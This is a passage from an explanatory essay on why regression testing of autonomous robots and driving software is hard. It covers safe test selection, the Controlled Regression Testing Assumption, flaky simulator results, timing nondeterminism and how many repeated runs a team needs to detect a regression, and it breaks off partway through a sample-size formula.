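# Why regression testing of autonomous robots is hard

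## What regression testing is and what it assumes

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to software to check that what worked before still works. The textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* defines regressing as returning to an earlier and usually worse state. A regression in software is behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is no longer acceptable because of it. If a bank adds phone payments to its app and this stops customers' standing orders from going out, that is a regression, even if the phone payments work.

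Autonomous robots need this kind of check at least as much as a banking app does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the ability to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. Its examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones that follow a person around. Engineers change the software in these robots all the time. They add a sensor, retrain the model that detects pedestrians or adjust a braking threshold, and any of these changes may break something they didn't mean to touch. But the methods for finding such faults come from ordinary software, where a program takes an input and returns an output, and they rest on assumptions that are harder to meet with a moving machine. These assumptions are easiest to see in the classical theory.

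### Tests, and how to run fewer of them

*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) defines a test case as a name, an input, and the output that the program's specification requires for that input. A test suite is a set of test cases. Testing also requires a test oracle, which determines whether the program's actual output is correct. The oracle can be an expected value, a rule, an older version of the program, or a person looking at the screen. For a function that averages numbers, it is little more than a check that two numbers are equal.

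A robot test case needs more than three parts. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), which relates 247 papers on robot testing to the international software-testing standard ISO 29119, divides a test case into four: a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition (the state after the test). Its running example is a robot that waits tables in a restaurant. The precondition for that robot includes its actual position, the position its software estimates, the map, the configuration, and the simulator or hardware on which the test runs. The three-part test case leaves these out, which works for an averaging function because it gives the same answer wherever it runs.

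Running every test again after a change, which testers call retest-all, is the simplest strategy, but it is expensive. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), cite estimates from around 1990 that maintenance takes up to two thirds of the cost of producing software, and regression testing up to half of the cost of maintenance. More recently, Greca and colleagues (2023) call retest-all impractical. They add that regression testing is increasingly central because of short release cycles and continuous integration, in which teams merge and test small changes all the time.

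Researchers have worked out three ways to save effort, which Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, survey together.

Minimisation removes redundant tests from a suite. The tester lists the requirements the suite has to cover, records which tests cover each one, and looks for the smallest set of tests that covers them all. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the suite grows. Tools therefore use rules of thumb, which can keep more tests than necessary. Yoo and Harman reproduce an example with six requirements, in which test t1 covers three and tests t2, t3 and t4 cover two each. A greedy method picks t1 first because it covers the most, then needs t2, t3 and t4 to cover the other three requirements. Those last three tests together cover all six, so t1 stays in the suite even though it is redundant.

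Prioritisation reorders the tests without deleting any. Formally, a function *f* assigns a score to every possible ordering of the suite, and the goal is to find the ordering with the highest score. The score is usually higher for orderings that find faults early, so that a tester who runs out of time has already run the tests most likely to find faults. Nobody knows in advance which tests will fail, so practical methods use substitutes, such as a test's past failures or the amount of code it executes.

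Selection picks, for one particular change, the existing tests worth running on the new version. The usual clue is which parts of the program each test executes. In their 1997 paper Rothermel and Harrold work through a short function, `avg`, that averages the numbers in a file and gives an error if it meets a negative one. It has three tests. An empty file should give 0 (t1), a file containing −1 should give an error (t2), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3 should give 2 (t3). Running the old version once with recording switched on shows which test passes through which part:

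| Part of `avg` | t1 (empty file) | t2 (−1) | t3 (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, first read, loop condition | yes | yes | yes |
| Check for a negative number | no | yes | yes |
| Error branch | no | yes | no |
| Handling of a valid number | no | no | yes |
| Computing and returning the average | yes | no | yes |

Now a programmer adds a line to the function's error branch and mistakenly deletes one from the part that handles valid numbers. Only t2 enters the error branch and only t3 handles valid numbers, so the tester reruns those two and skips t1. If the programmer had instead added a check at the very top of the function, every test would have run it, and selection would not have ruled any out.

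Rothermel and Harrold's tool selects tests mechanically. It draws a flow chart of each version and steps through the two side by side. Wherever they first differ, it selects every test that took that path in the old version, according to the recording. It can do this without running the new version.

### Safe selection and the condition it needs

Skipping a test is acceptable only if it could not have exposed a fault. Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method safe when it never leaves out a test that could have. Their 1996 paper also defines inclusiveness, which measures how close a method comes to being safe. If a suite has *n* tests whose output differs between the old and new versions, and a method selects *m* of them, its inclusiveness is 100 × *m*/*n* per cent, so selecting two of eight gives 25 per cent. A safe method scores 100 per cent for every program, change and suite.

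It is a little surprising that such methods exist, and each step of the argument that they do relies on an assumption.

The tests that matter are the fault-revealing ones, on which the new version gives a wrong answer. No general procedure can identify them in advance, so Rothermel and Harrold consider the broader set of tests whose output has changed. This set includes every fault-revealing test if the old version passed every test and the tester has removed the obsolete ones, whose input or expected output no longer fits the new specification. The old output is then still correct for every remaining test, so any wrong output from the new version must differ from it.

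No procedure can identify exactly the tests whose output will change, either, so tools select a still larger set. If only the code differs between the old run and the new one, a test's output can change only if the test executes new or edited code, or used to execute code that the programmer has since deleted. Rothermel and Harrold call these tests modification-traversing. A tool can find them from its recordings, though it will occasionally include an unnecessary test. Rerunning all of them will expose every fault that the old suite could have exposed.

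The Controlled Regression Testing Assumption is that nothing but the code differs between test runs, and the proof of safety holds only under this assumption. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) describes the assumption as common in regression-testing experiments and concludes that adopting it does not harm the validity of the results. That seems fair for comparing selection methods on the same programs, but it does not help a tester whose equipment cannot keep everything except the code the same.

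Rothermel and Harrold acknowledged that not everyone could meet this assumption. If a team moves a program to a machine with less memory, the program may fail on a test that touches no changed line. In 1996 they also listed nondeterminism, dependence on time, and interaction with the external environment as factors that are hard, though not necessarily impossible, to control. All three are typical of robots. They advised testers to keep the assumption and look for ways to satisfy it. They reasoned that testers who cannot reproduce a behaviour on demand cannot be sure they have tested it, because whether it occurs in a given session is partly luck. For testers who cannot control these factors and have a limited budget, they conjectured that tests which execute changed code are still the better ones to rerun.

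### The three assumptions in plain words

Classical regression testing assumes that repeating a test on an unchanged system gives the same result, that the correct result is known, and that a change affects only nearby parts of the system.

Controlled regression testing ensures that the same code gives the same result each time it runs the same test. Without this repeatability, a test that passed yesterday and fails today is only weak evidence that the edit in between is at fault. Regression testing also depends on knowing the right result. Each test case includes an expected output, and the method assumes that the old version passed every test, an assumption nobody can check without an oracle.

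The safety proof does not need the assumption about nearness. If every test in the suite executes the changed code, as with the check at the top of `avg`, Rothermel and Harrold's method selects every test and remains safe. When the assumption holds, a developer can run fewer tests and failures are easier to diagnose, since a tester who knows that an edit can only affect three behaviours knows where to look when one of them goes wrong. A developer could in principle give up the assumption and run more tests, which is a small burden for a function that runs in a millisecond but a large one for a car on a test track.

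### A robot's software from sensors to motors

Gammelli and colleagues describe robot software as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. In a driverless car, cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and satellite positioning produce raw data. Localization estimates the car's position on the map. Perception identifies what is around the car, such as vehicles, pedestrians and the colour of a traffic light, and prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Architecture 1.0*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, has much the same layout, with prediction placed inside perception. Data flows mostly one way, from localization to perception and planning, from perception to planning, and from planning to control. Each module therefore works on the output of other modules,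 including any errors.

The modules also run concurrently, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a four-rotor drone. Object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, while the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. The planner produces a new path about ten times a second from the latest detections and map. A flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. Gammelli and colleagues suggest picturing the system as a graph of components with data flowing between them.

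In research and much of industry, the Robot Operating System (ROS) connects these components. Despite its name, ROS is middleware, a layer through which separate programs exchange data. Each program is a node. A node publishes messages on a named topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them, so publishers and subscribers don't have to refer to each other. For a single request and reply, such as fetching part of a map, one node can call a service that another node offers. In the restaurant robot of Chur and colleagues, one node publishes laser scans. A localization node subscribes to them, combines them with odometry (an estimate of movement, usually based on wheel rotation) and keeps publishing an estimate of the robot's position. The navigation software uses this estimate to steer around tables and people.

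The designers of the current generation, ROS 2, chose this loose, asynchronous arrangement because sensors and programs run at different rates. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, defend the choice but concede that it can make deterministic execution harder. They also report running between 32,000 and 33,000 automated tests on ROS 2 itself, so the message-passing software seems to suit ordinary testing. Whether a message arrived has a definite answer, but whether the path it contained was a good one is much less clear-cut.

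The robot's actions affect what its sensors pick up next, which matters for the classical method. If a new planner steers ten centimetres further to the left, every later camera image differs from the one the old planner would have received. The tester can fix the starting situation, but the later input depends on the code under test.

The other is that neural networks make up a growing share of the stack. Autoware's default system is still rule-based, though some parts, such as its lidar object detectors, are already learned models. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* sets out a roadmap for replacing hand-coded modules with learned ones step by step, up to a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory. It acknowledges that such a network is hard to debug and validate, since the network has no separate lane detection or traffic-light detection for an engineer to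 inspect. Neural networks also don't suit a method that looks for changed lines of code, because retraining can alter most of a network's weights while the code that runs it stays the same.

### Do robots break the assumptions, or only bend them?

Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, argue that robots break these assumptions. A robot's behaviour depends on surroundings that vary and can't be fully predicted, so test results vary too. This makes it very hard to write an oracle or to tell which software change caused which change in behaviour. One source of variation they give is a race condition, in which several nodes use the same sensor data in an order that differs from run to run, and an error appears only with certain timings. The effects of a small edit may also spread far from it, cascading through perception, planning and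 control. They add that the tests are bulky sensor recordings and simulation logs that go out of date as the software changes, that very slight violations can matter in driving, and that a single run may need a hardware rig or a stretch of road.

Jiang and colleagues base this argument on how the systems are built. They did not measure how often a robot's test gives different results when repeated, or how much of the system an edit affects. They selected 122 studies published between 2012 and 2024 from 2,100 search results. Of these, 65 concern prioritisation, 43 selection and 29 minimisation, with some studies counted more than once. By type of research, 88 fall under traditional software testing, 22 under machine learning and 12 under a hybrid of the two.

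Nearly three quarters of the work therefore comes from the traditional side, and probably less than the remaining quarter concerns robots. Jiang and colleagues describe the machine-learning group in one place as approaches based on machine learning and in another as research on testing machine learning. A learned model that ranks the tests of a payroll program fits only the first description. They also included studies that might merely transfer to robots, and they say the newer techniques were not designed specifically for ROS-based systems. Chur and colleagues, who started from robotics papers, found a related gap, with 43 papers on testing in simulation but only seven on integration tests, which check that components work together.

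A software engineer could fairly object that none of this is peculiar to robots. Ordinary test suites also contain flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with no change to code or test. According to *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), flakiness accounted for 84 per cent of the cases at Google in which a test went from pass to fail after developers had submitted a change. A change to ordinary software can also have effects through dependencies that nobody is tracking. *Names Are All You Need* (2026) presents a test selection tool for Python programs that was safe for 99.6 per cent of the changes examined. It was unsafe for two, and in one of those it missed two test files because of a call inside an external library that the tool does not analyse. Yoo and Harman had already identified third-party components as a difficulty, since users cannot see inside them. On this view, robots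 have more flakiness, vaguer specifications and longer chains of dependence than other software, and they need more of the same remedies.

When ordinary software breaks these assumptions, engineers can often fix the problem in a way they can't for a robot. A flaky test in a web service usually has a cause inside the computers that an engineer can find and remove, which makes the test reliable. But the drone has to cope with wind like the gust that pushed it sideways, so a test without wind would test something easier. The oracle is also harder to fix for a robot, because there is no single correct path around a parked van in the way that 2 is the correct average of 1, 2 and 3 in every version of `avg`.

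Simulation blurs this distinction. In a simulator, the wind, the van and the pedestrians are all software, so an engineer can in principle restore them to exactly the state they had when the old version ran. That would be controlled regression testing much as Rothermel and Harrold meant it. Whether simulators achieve this in practice depends on how closely two runs of the same robot software in the same simulated scenario agree.

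## Why the same robot test gives different results

Two runs of the same software in the same simulated scenario often give different results. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 driving scenarios ten times each in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many researchers use. In 40 scenarios (31.3 per cent), the ten runs did not all give the same result. In one of these, a red car is in the test car's way at a four-way junction. In some runs the test car gets through safely. In others it hits the red car, both cars get stuck, or the test car gets stuck and then pushes on, hitting the red car and a motorcyclist.

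A crash that first appears after an update may therefore have nothing to do with the update.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Randomness, uncontrolled timing, sensitivity to tiny differences and flakiness are separate things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Engineers still tend to call all differences between runs of the same test "random" or "flaky".

A system is random when some step in it depends on chance. A lidar pointed at the same wall returns slightly different distances each time, and some software draws random numbers on purpose. Software that uses a pseudo-random generator is harder to classify. The generator computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so a robot arm that samples these numbers can still repeat itself exactly. A system is non-deterministic if its output can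 differ between runs with the same declared inputs. The arm is therefore non-deterministic unless the tester declares the seed as an input, in which case it may be deterministic.

When timing is uncontrolled, a test's result can depend on factors such as which of two messages arrives first or how busy the processor is, even if every part of the system is deterministic. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the planning modules of Autoware and of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Both planners gave identical output for identical input, but the complete systems still drove differently from run to run because the planner's input depended on which messages had arrived when planning started.

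A deterministic system can also be so sensitive that a tiny difference in its input leads to a very different result. Suppose a tester puts a car back on its starting mark, but two centimetres to the right of where it stood before, and this time it clips the kerb. The software would always respond the same way to those sensor readings, but to a tester who can't measure the two centimetres, it looks as though the same test gave two results. Sensitivity also magnifies small effects of noise and timing that would otherwise hardly matter.

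A test is flaky when its verdict changes between runs, so flakiness depends on what the test checks as well as on how the system behaves. A car may take a slightly different path on every run and still go through the same red light each time, so the test fails consistently. But in the scenario with the most varied results in the 2025 study, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run. The driving looked the same each time, but the simulator's collision sensor counted anywhere from zero to five collisions.

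### Where the differences come from

Real sensors are noisy, and developers of simulators often add artificial noise to imitate them. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this noise on a simulated lap of the Monza circuit by an autonomous racing car. They used the control software that had driven the real car there in June 2023 at up to 267 km/h. They replayed the recorded target path instead of running the planner, so the controller had the same path to follow every time. They ran the simulation 30 times with sensor noise and 30 times without, and measured how far the car strayed sideways from the path.

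Leaving out the sensor noise made the standard deviation between runs, a measure of their spread, 2.8 times smaller, but the runs still differed. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so sensor noise accounted for about 1 − 1/2.8², or 87 per cent, of the variance. Other sources accounted for the remaining 13 per cent or so.

Sagmeister and colleagues give two main causes for the rest. First, their software consists of ROS 2 nodes that run asynchronously, so small changes in computing time affect which message a node has when it starts its next calculation. The second cause is the solver inside the controller, which chooses its steering by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. The solver improves a guess step by step, and if it uses the clock to decide when to stop or when to adjust its settings, a busy processor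 can lead to a slightly different answer. They did not measure how much each cause contributed.

This variation also affected how they judged the simulator. The best run of their most detailed vehicle model came within 2.7 per cent of the real car's largest sideways error, while the average run was off by about ten centimetres. If they had run the model only once, they might have overrated or underrated it.

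Rounding errors can make the same test give different results if the order of calculations changes between runs. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions matters. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding alone makes a result slightly wrong but still repeatable. The same program on the same hardware, with the same settings and the same order of operations, makes the same error every time. But graphics processors and multi-core chips split a calculation among many units, and the order in which these finish can vary. The rounding can then differ too, and a sensitive system can amplify the difference.

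Game engines add more variation. The driving simulator CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for games, and games need to respond quickly but do not need to produce identical results each time. An engine advances the simulated world in small time steps, and many games set the length of each step to the time the previous frame took to draw. A car at 50 km/h moves about 23 centimetres in a sixtieth of a second and 46 in a thirtieth, so one slow frame changes the positions at which the engine checks for contact. Engineers can fix the step length, but the engine may still divide its work among several processor cores in an order they cannot control.

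Learned policies, which are neural networks that choose a robot's actions, can add randomness of their own. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) worked with a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. Its final stage turns randomly sampled numbers into actions that suit the images, the instruction and the arm's position. Sampling is useful when, for example, the arm can go round an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average of the two paths would hit the obstacle, and sampling lets the policy pick one side. However, it also means the arm may move differently each time from the same starting position. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so the runs drift further apart.

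Valle and colleagues also studied two systems in which the variation came from other sources. One was the software that the company Orona uses to assign elevators to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the software searches for good assignments with a genetic algorithm, which changes candidate solutions at random. The other was a small wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo, where most of the variation came from the physics engine, image processing and delays in ROS messages. Fixing the random seed should make the elevator tests repeatable, but it would probably reduce the wheeled robot's variation only a little.

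### How a message ten milliseconds late changes a path

The input to a planner such as Apollo's depends on when messages arrive. Huai and colleagues describe how the planner keeps the latest message it has received on each topic, such as the car's position, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. At the start of each cycle, it takes a snapshot of these messages and uses it to plan.

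A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a parked van. To pass the van, it must use the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching at the same speed. The first car's planner runs every 100 milliseconds. It pulls out if the oncoming car is at least 120 metres away and otherwise waits behind the van. Once it has begun a manoeuvre, it does not reverse it unless something unexpected happens. In one run, a message arrives just in time for the planner's cycle. In another, the processor is briefly busy and the same message arrives ten milliseconds later, too late for that cycle.

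| Time | Message on time | Message 10 ms late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Latest distance is 121 m; the van is still too far ahead to need a decision | The same |
| 95 ms | New distance arrives: 119 m | |
| 100 ms | Planner uses 119 m and decides to wait | Planner uses the old 121 m and decides to pull out |
| 105 ms | | New distance arrives: 119 m |
| 200 ms | Car is braking | Planner has the newer distance, but the car has begun to pull out and carries on |
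| 3 s | Car has almost stopped behind the van | Car is alongside the van |

A message reached the planner ten milliseconds later in one run than in the other, so the planner used it one planning cycle later. The gap to the oncoming car was so close to the planner's limit that this delay changed its decision, even though it followed its rule correctly in both runs. Three seconds later the cameras in the two runs were seeing different things, and no later message would bring the runs back together. If the oncoming car had been 200 metres away, the same delay would have made no difference.

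Huai and colleagues found another example in Apollo. The car has to get round a stationary vehicle near a traffic light, where another vehicle is waiting for green. In 16 of 20 simulations of this scenario, the car stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In others, it pulled up beside the waiting vehicle, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit that vehicle.

### How much results vary in simulators

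Early measurements covered only the simulator. In 2021 Chance and colleagues ran the same scenes repeatedly in the simulator CARLA, with pedestrians and vehicles carrying out fixed actions, and compared their paths between runs. Some paths were as much as 59 centimetres from the average. The team considered a deviation of one centimetre acceptable for testing in a city. CARLA stayed within that only when the computer ran at 75 per cent of its capacity or less and the team stopped the simulation at the first collision. Collisions probably matter so much because a tiny difference in where two vehicles touch can send them off in different directions.

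Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, then included driving software in the simulations. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator, driving software and test type, and ran each test ten times. For most combinations, they scored every run on up to four measures, covering lane keeping and the distances to other vehicles, fixed objects and the destination. They called a test hard flaky if its verdict on a measure changed between runs, which matches the ordinary meaning of flaky. If only the score varied, they called this soft flakiness and measured it as the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

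| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Tests with changing verdicts, on the worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several separate modules) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows have the same simulator and the same driver. The lane-keeping verdict changed in 66 per cent of tests with other traffic and varied conditions, but in only about 1 per cent on an empty road, so it makes little sense to describe a simulator as flaky without giving the test conditions.

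The scores can also vary without changing the verdicts. For Transfuser's distance to the destination, 98 per cent of the tests varied by more than 5 per cent of the largest variation that Amini and colleagues saw on that measure. But the scores on that measure covered a range of only 0.08, and no verdict changed.

Two members of the team watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see whether simulator glitches explained the differences between runs. In 28 tests, the runs looked like ordinary driving and differed in ways such as whether the car stopped for no reason or hit another vehicle. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning round. One contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared from under the car. Discarding the odd runs as glitches would therefore have discarded possible failures of the driving software. Running each test only once also hides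 failures. When the team ran 1,000 random tests of Pylot once each, 19 broke the rule on distance to other vehicles, compared with 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result.

Osikowicz and colleagues got their figure of 31.3 per cent by testing TransFuser++, a successor of Transfuser that also drives with a single network. They split the routes of CARLA's official benchmark into shorter scenarios and checked eight safety rules, including those on collisions and red lights. They counted a scenario as potentially flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs. A scenario could meet this definition without its verdict changing, since a run with one collision and a run with two both fail. Therefore, at most 31.3 per cent of the scenarios sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

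A follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short scenarios, each built around one dangerous event. Of these, 96 scenarios, or 43.6 per cent, gave varying results over ten runs. The scenarios had changed along with the simulator, so the higher figure does not show that CARLA has become less repeatable. Most of the variation was in collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic. Counts of red-light violations hardly varied.

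The study also compared the runs step by step and found differences between runs in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, which points to the way CARLA sets up a scenario and not to the driving software. The study reports that the similarity of two runs fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds, but this figure is the product of the similarities of all the sensor readings and driving commands up to that moment. At 20 steps a second that is 480 numbers, and 480 numbers of about 0.995 multiply to roughly 0.09, so on average the runs were still more than 99 per cent alike at each step. These small differences still changed the recorded violations in 96 scenarios, but not in the other 124.

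CARLA's results do not hold for every simulator. MetaDrive is a simpler program without pedestrians or cyclists. Osikowicz and colleagues found no varying results in 200 MetaDrive scenarios in the 2025 study and three in 1,000 in the follow-up. The driving software was also different and much simpler, so the comparison does not isolate the simulator's effect, but it does show that a driving simulation can be almost perfectly repeatable.

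Huai and colleagues tested whether known failures recur when the same scenario is run again. They took 658 simulated collisions involving Apollo, from scenarios that existing test generators had produced, and ran each scenario nine more times. Between 564 and 598 of the collisions recurred in each round, but only 471 (71.6 per cent) recurred in all nine. An engineer who fixed a bug, reran one of the other 187 scenarios and saw no collision could not tell whether the fix had worked.

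### Is ordinary software any better?

Ordinary software also has many flaky tests, and at Google they caused most of the new test failures that followed a change. *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (Berglund, Grube and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 59 per cent of developers frequently dealt with flaky tests. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues automatically generated tests for 36 web services, ran each test 100 times on each of two computers, and found flaky tests in 31 of the services.

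These figures can't be compared directly with the 31.3 per cent of CARLA scenarios. The Google result covers only new failures, and the survey counted developers rather than tests. Zhang and colleagues counted a service if any of its many generated tests was flaky, and they cite earlier work in which generation tools produced flaky tests more often than developers did. The figures show that flakiness is normal in both robot tests and other tests, but not that robot tests are flakier.

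The causes show the difference more clearly. Zhang and colleagues inspected nearly 3,000 failing tests and found that the most common causes were differences in the environment where the program ran, messages whose wording depends on that environment, and stored data left over from earlier requests. They illustrate the general problem with a service that estimates a price and adds a random amount to it, so a test that expects one exact total will pass only occasionally. Testers can fix this by not checking the part that varies, and the test is still useful for everything else. With a car, the part that varies may be the distance to a cyclist, which is exactly what the tester needs to check.

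Berglund and colleagues compared ordinary and machine-learning software at Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops software for autonomous driving. They interviewed nine employees and studied test cases and discussion threads. The interviewees said that machine-learning systems have more tests with flaky behaviour. But Berglund and colleagues concluded that the tests themselves are no flakier than other tests, because the variation comes from the system under test. Developers will therefore often find nothing to fix in the test itself.

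This account comes from nine people at one company, and they use the word "flaky" too broadly in some of their examples. They include tests whose results change after engineers retrain a model. Retraining changes the system, so a changed result may be a genuine regression. A better example is a test that Zenseact's engineers loosened after it failed. It still failed for some team members because their computers had different hardware.

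### Making runs repeatable

Removing the variation would restore something like the controlled conditions that Rothermel and Harrold assumed. Engineers have three main tools for this, each addressing a different source of variation.

Fixing the seeds makes every random number the same in each run, including simulated sensor noise, the choices of simulated drivers and the numbers a learned policy samples. This takes almost no effort, but it can fail when comparing versions. If all parts of the program draw from one generator and the new version draws one extra number early on, every later draw shifts by one place, so the two versions get different noise from the same seed. Giving each component its own generator and seed largely avoids this. A fixed seed also tests only one sample of the noise, and the robot may pass with that sample and fail with the next. Fixing the seeds does not control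 the order in which messages arrive.

Lockstep simulation solves part of the timing problem. The simulator computes one step, sends the sensor data to the driving software, and waits for a command before computing the next step, so it no longer matters whether a computer needs two seconds or ten to simulate one second of driving. However, a slow component, such as a large neural network, slows down the whole simulation because every step has to wait for it.

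Lockstep also hides regressions in computing time. If a new perception model takes 300 milliseconds where the old one took 80, a car on a real road at 50 km/h travels about three metres further before it can react. In lockstep, the simulated world pauses while the model computes, so the extra delay has no effect on the test.

Lockstep alone does not make a simulator repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues ran CARLA in lockstep and still saw varying results in 43.6 per cent of scenarios. They suspect that a known fault in CARLA's collision detection explains some of the variation. Some causes are much easier to remove. In their 2025 study, MetaDrive did not reset properly between scenarios, and its runs were identical once they explicitly restarted it before each one. Leftover data in web services is the same kind of fault and has the same fix.

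Deterministic scheduling fixes the order in which nodes run and which message each reads. The crudest way is to run everything on one processor core. Chance and colleagues cite rr, a debugger that does this to replay a program's execution exactly. A driving system that normally spreads its work over many cores would be far too slow on one. More refined methods require changes to the driving software. Huai and colleagues mention an earlier team that showed Apollo-like modules to be deterministic in isolation, but only after significant modifications.

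The tool DeFT is designed to reproduce a planner's paths without changing the software. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a simulation, then infers which combination of messages the planner probably had in each cycle. It feeds that combination to the planner and checks whether the original path comes out. DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of the planner's 231,463 original paths, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced 1,116 on average. DeFT also recovered the faulty path behind each of the 658 collisions every time.

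DeFT reconstructs the inputs afterwards because recording them inside the planner would have added about 50 milliseconds to a 220-millisecond cycle, changing the timing it was meant to capture. As a result, DeFT covers only the planner, and its tests will not reveal faults in perception or faults that arise because the planner was slow.

Shortening the scenario also helps reproduce failures. Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging, a method that keeps removing parts of a failing input for as long as the failure remains. The original method checks for the failure with a single run, which does not work if the failure is intermittent, so they used repeated runs and a statistical comparison. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full ones. This fits the finding that differences between runs build up over time, since a shorter test leaves less time for that.

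With all these remedies, a robot that passes under the test schedule may still fail under another. In the example with the parked van, an engineer could fix the schedule so that the message always arrives at 95 milliseconds, and the car would wait behind the van in every run. On a crowded street, with more pedestrians to detect and a busier processor, the message might arrive at 105 milliseconds and the car would pull out. Repeating the test under the fixed schedule would not reveal this. A software update can also make messages arrive late on the road, for example if a new version of another module uses more of the processor, while the test schedule stays the same.

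Engineers can keep tests repeatable and still cover more than one timing by choosing several schedules, including some with late messages and a heavily loaded processor, and recording each one with its seeds. They can then replay any failure exactly and test the old and new versions under the same conditions. They still need measurements from real robots to decide which delays are realistic, and the result is a pass rate rather than a single pass or fail.

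## How many runs it takes to detect a regression

If a test can pass on one run and fail on the next, a single failure after an update does not show that the update broke anything. But an update can change how often the test fails. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this idea to define regression for software agents built on language models, which also behave differently from run to run. The new version has regressed if its probability of passing is lower than the old version's by more than a margin the team chose beforehand. This definition suits robots just as well. Testers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they have to estimate them from repeated runs, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate.

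### False regressions and missed ones

Suppose a team has 1,000 simulated scenarios and its robot passes each one 99 per cent of the time. The team runs every scenario once, installs an update that changes nothing, and runs them all again. Each scenario has a 0.99 × 0.01 chance of passing before the update and failing after it, so about ten will look like regressions. About ten others will fail first and then pass, as if the update had fixed them.

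Rerunning only the suspicious scenarios removes many false alarms and takes few extra runs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a tool that searches simulations for divergent behaviour. Of 412 divergences that first exceeded its threshold, 53 (12.9 per cent) fell below it when the tool repeated the runs and took the median. However, this method doesn't catch regressions that the first run missed. A scenario whose pass rate has dropped from 99 to 80 per cent still passes a single run four times out of five, and when it passes, it isn't rerun.

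A team could instead run every scenario three times and accept the new version only if it passes all three. A scenario with probability *q* of passing each run passes all three with probability *q*³. For *q* = 0.9 this is 0.73, so the rule rejects an acceptable version more than a quarter of the time. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026), a benchmark that uses three simulated runs per verdict, reports that requiring all three runs to pass rejects some correct repairs. The table gives the chance that a scenario passes under four rules, first when *q* is still 0.9 and then when it has fallen.

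| Rule | Pass rate still 0.9 | Fallen to 0.7 | Fallen to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 run out of 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pass at least 2 out of 3 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Pass 3 out of 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Pass at least 9 out of 10 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

With three runs, a stricter pass rule catches more regressions but also raises more false alarms. Only more runs can improve that tradeoff. Requiring nine passes in ten runs accepts the unchanged version about as often as requiring three in three, and it misses far fewer regressions.

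### Significance and power

Statisticians describe the two kinds of error with two numbers. The significance level is the chance that a test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and most people set it at 5 per cent. Power is the chance that the test raises an alarm when a change of a given size really has happened, and a common target is 80 per cent. A tester who fixes both numbers, and decides how small a change is worth detecting, can work out how many runs to do. If the old version fails at rate *p*₁ and the new one at rate *p*₂, the number of runs of each version is roughly

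*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

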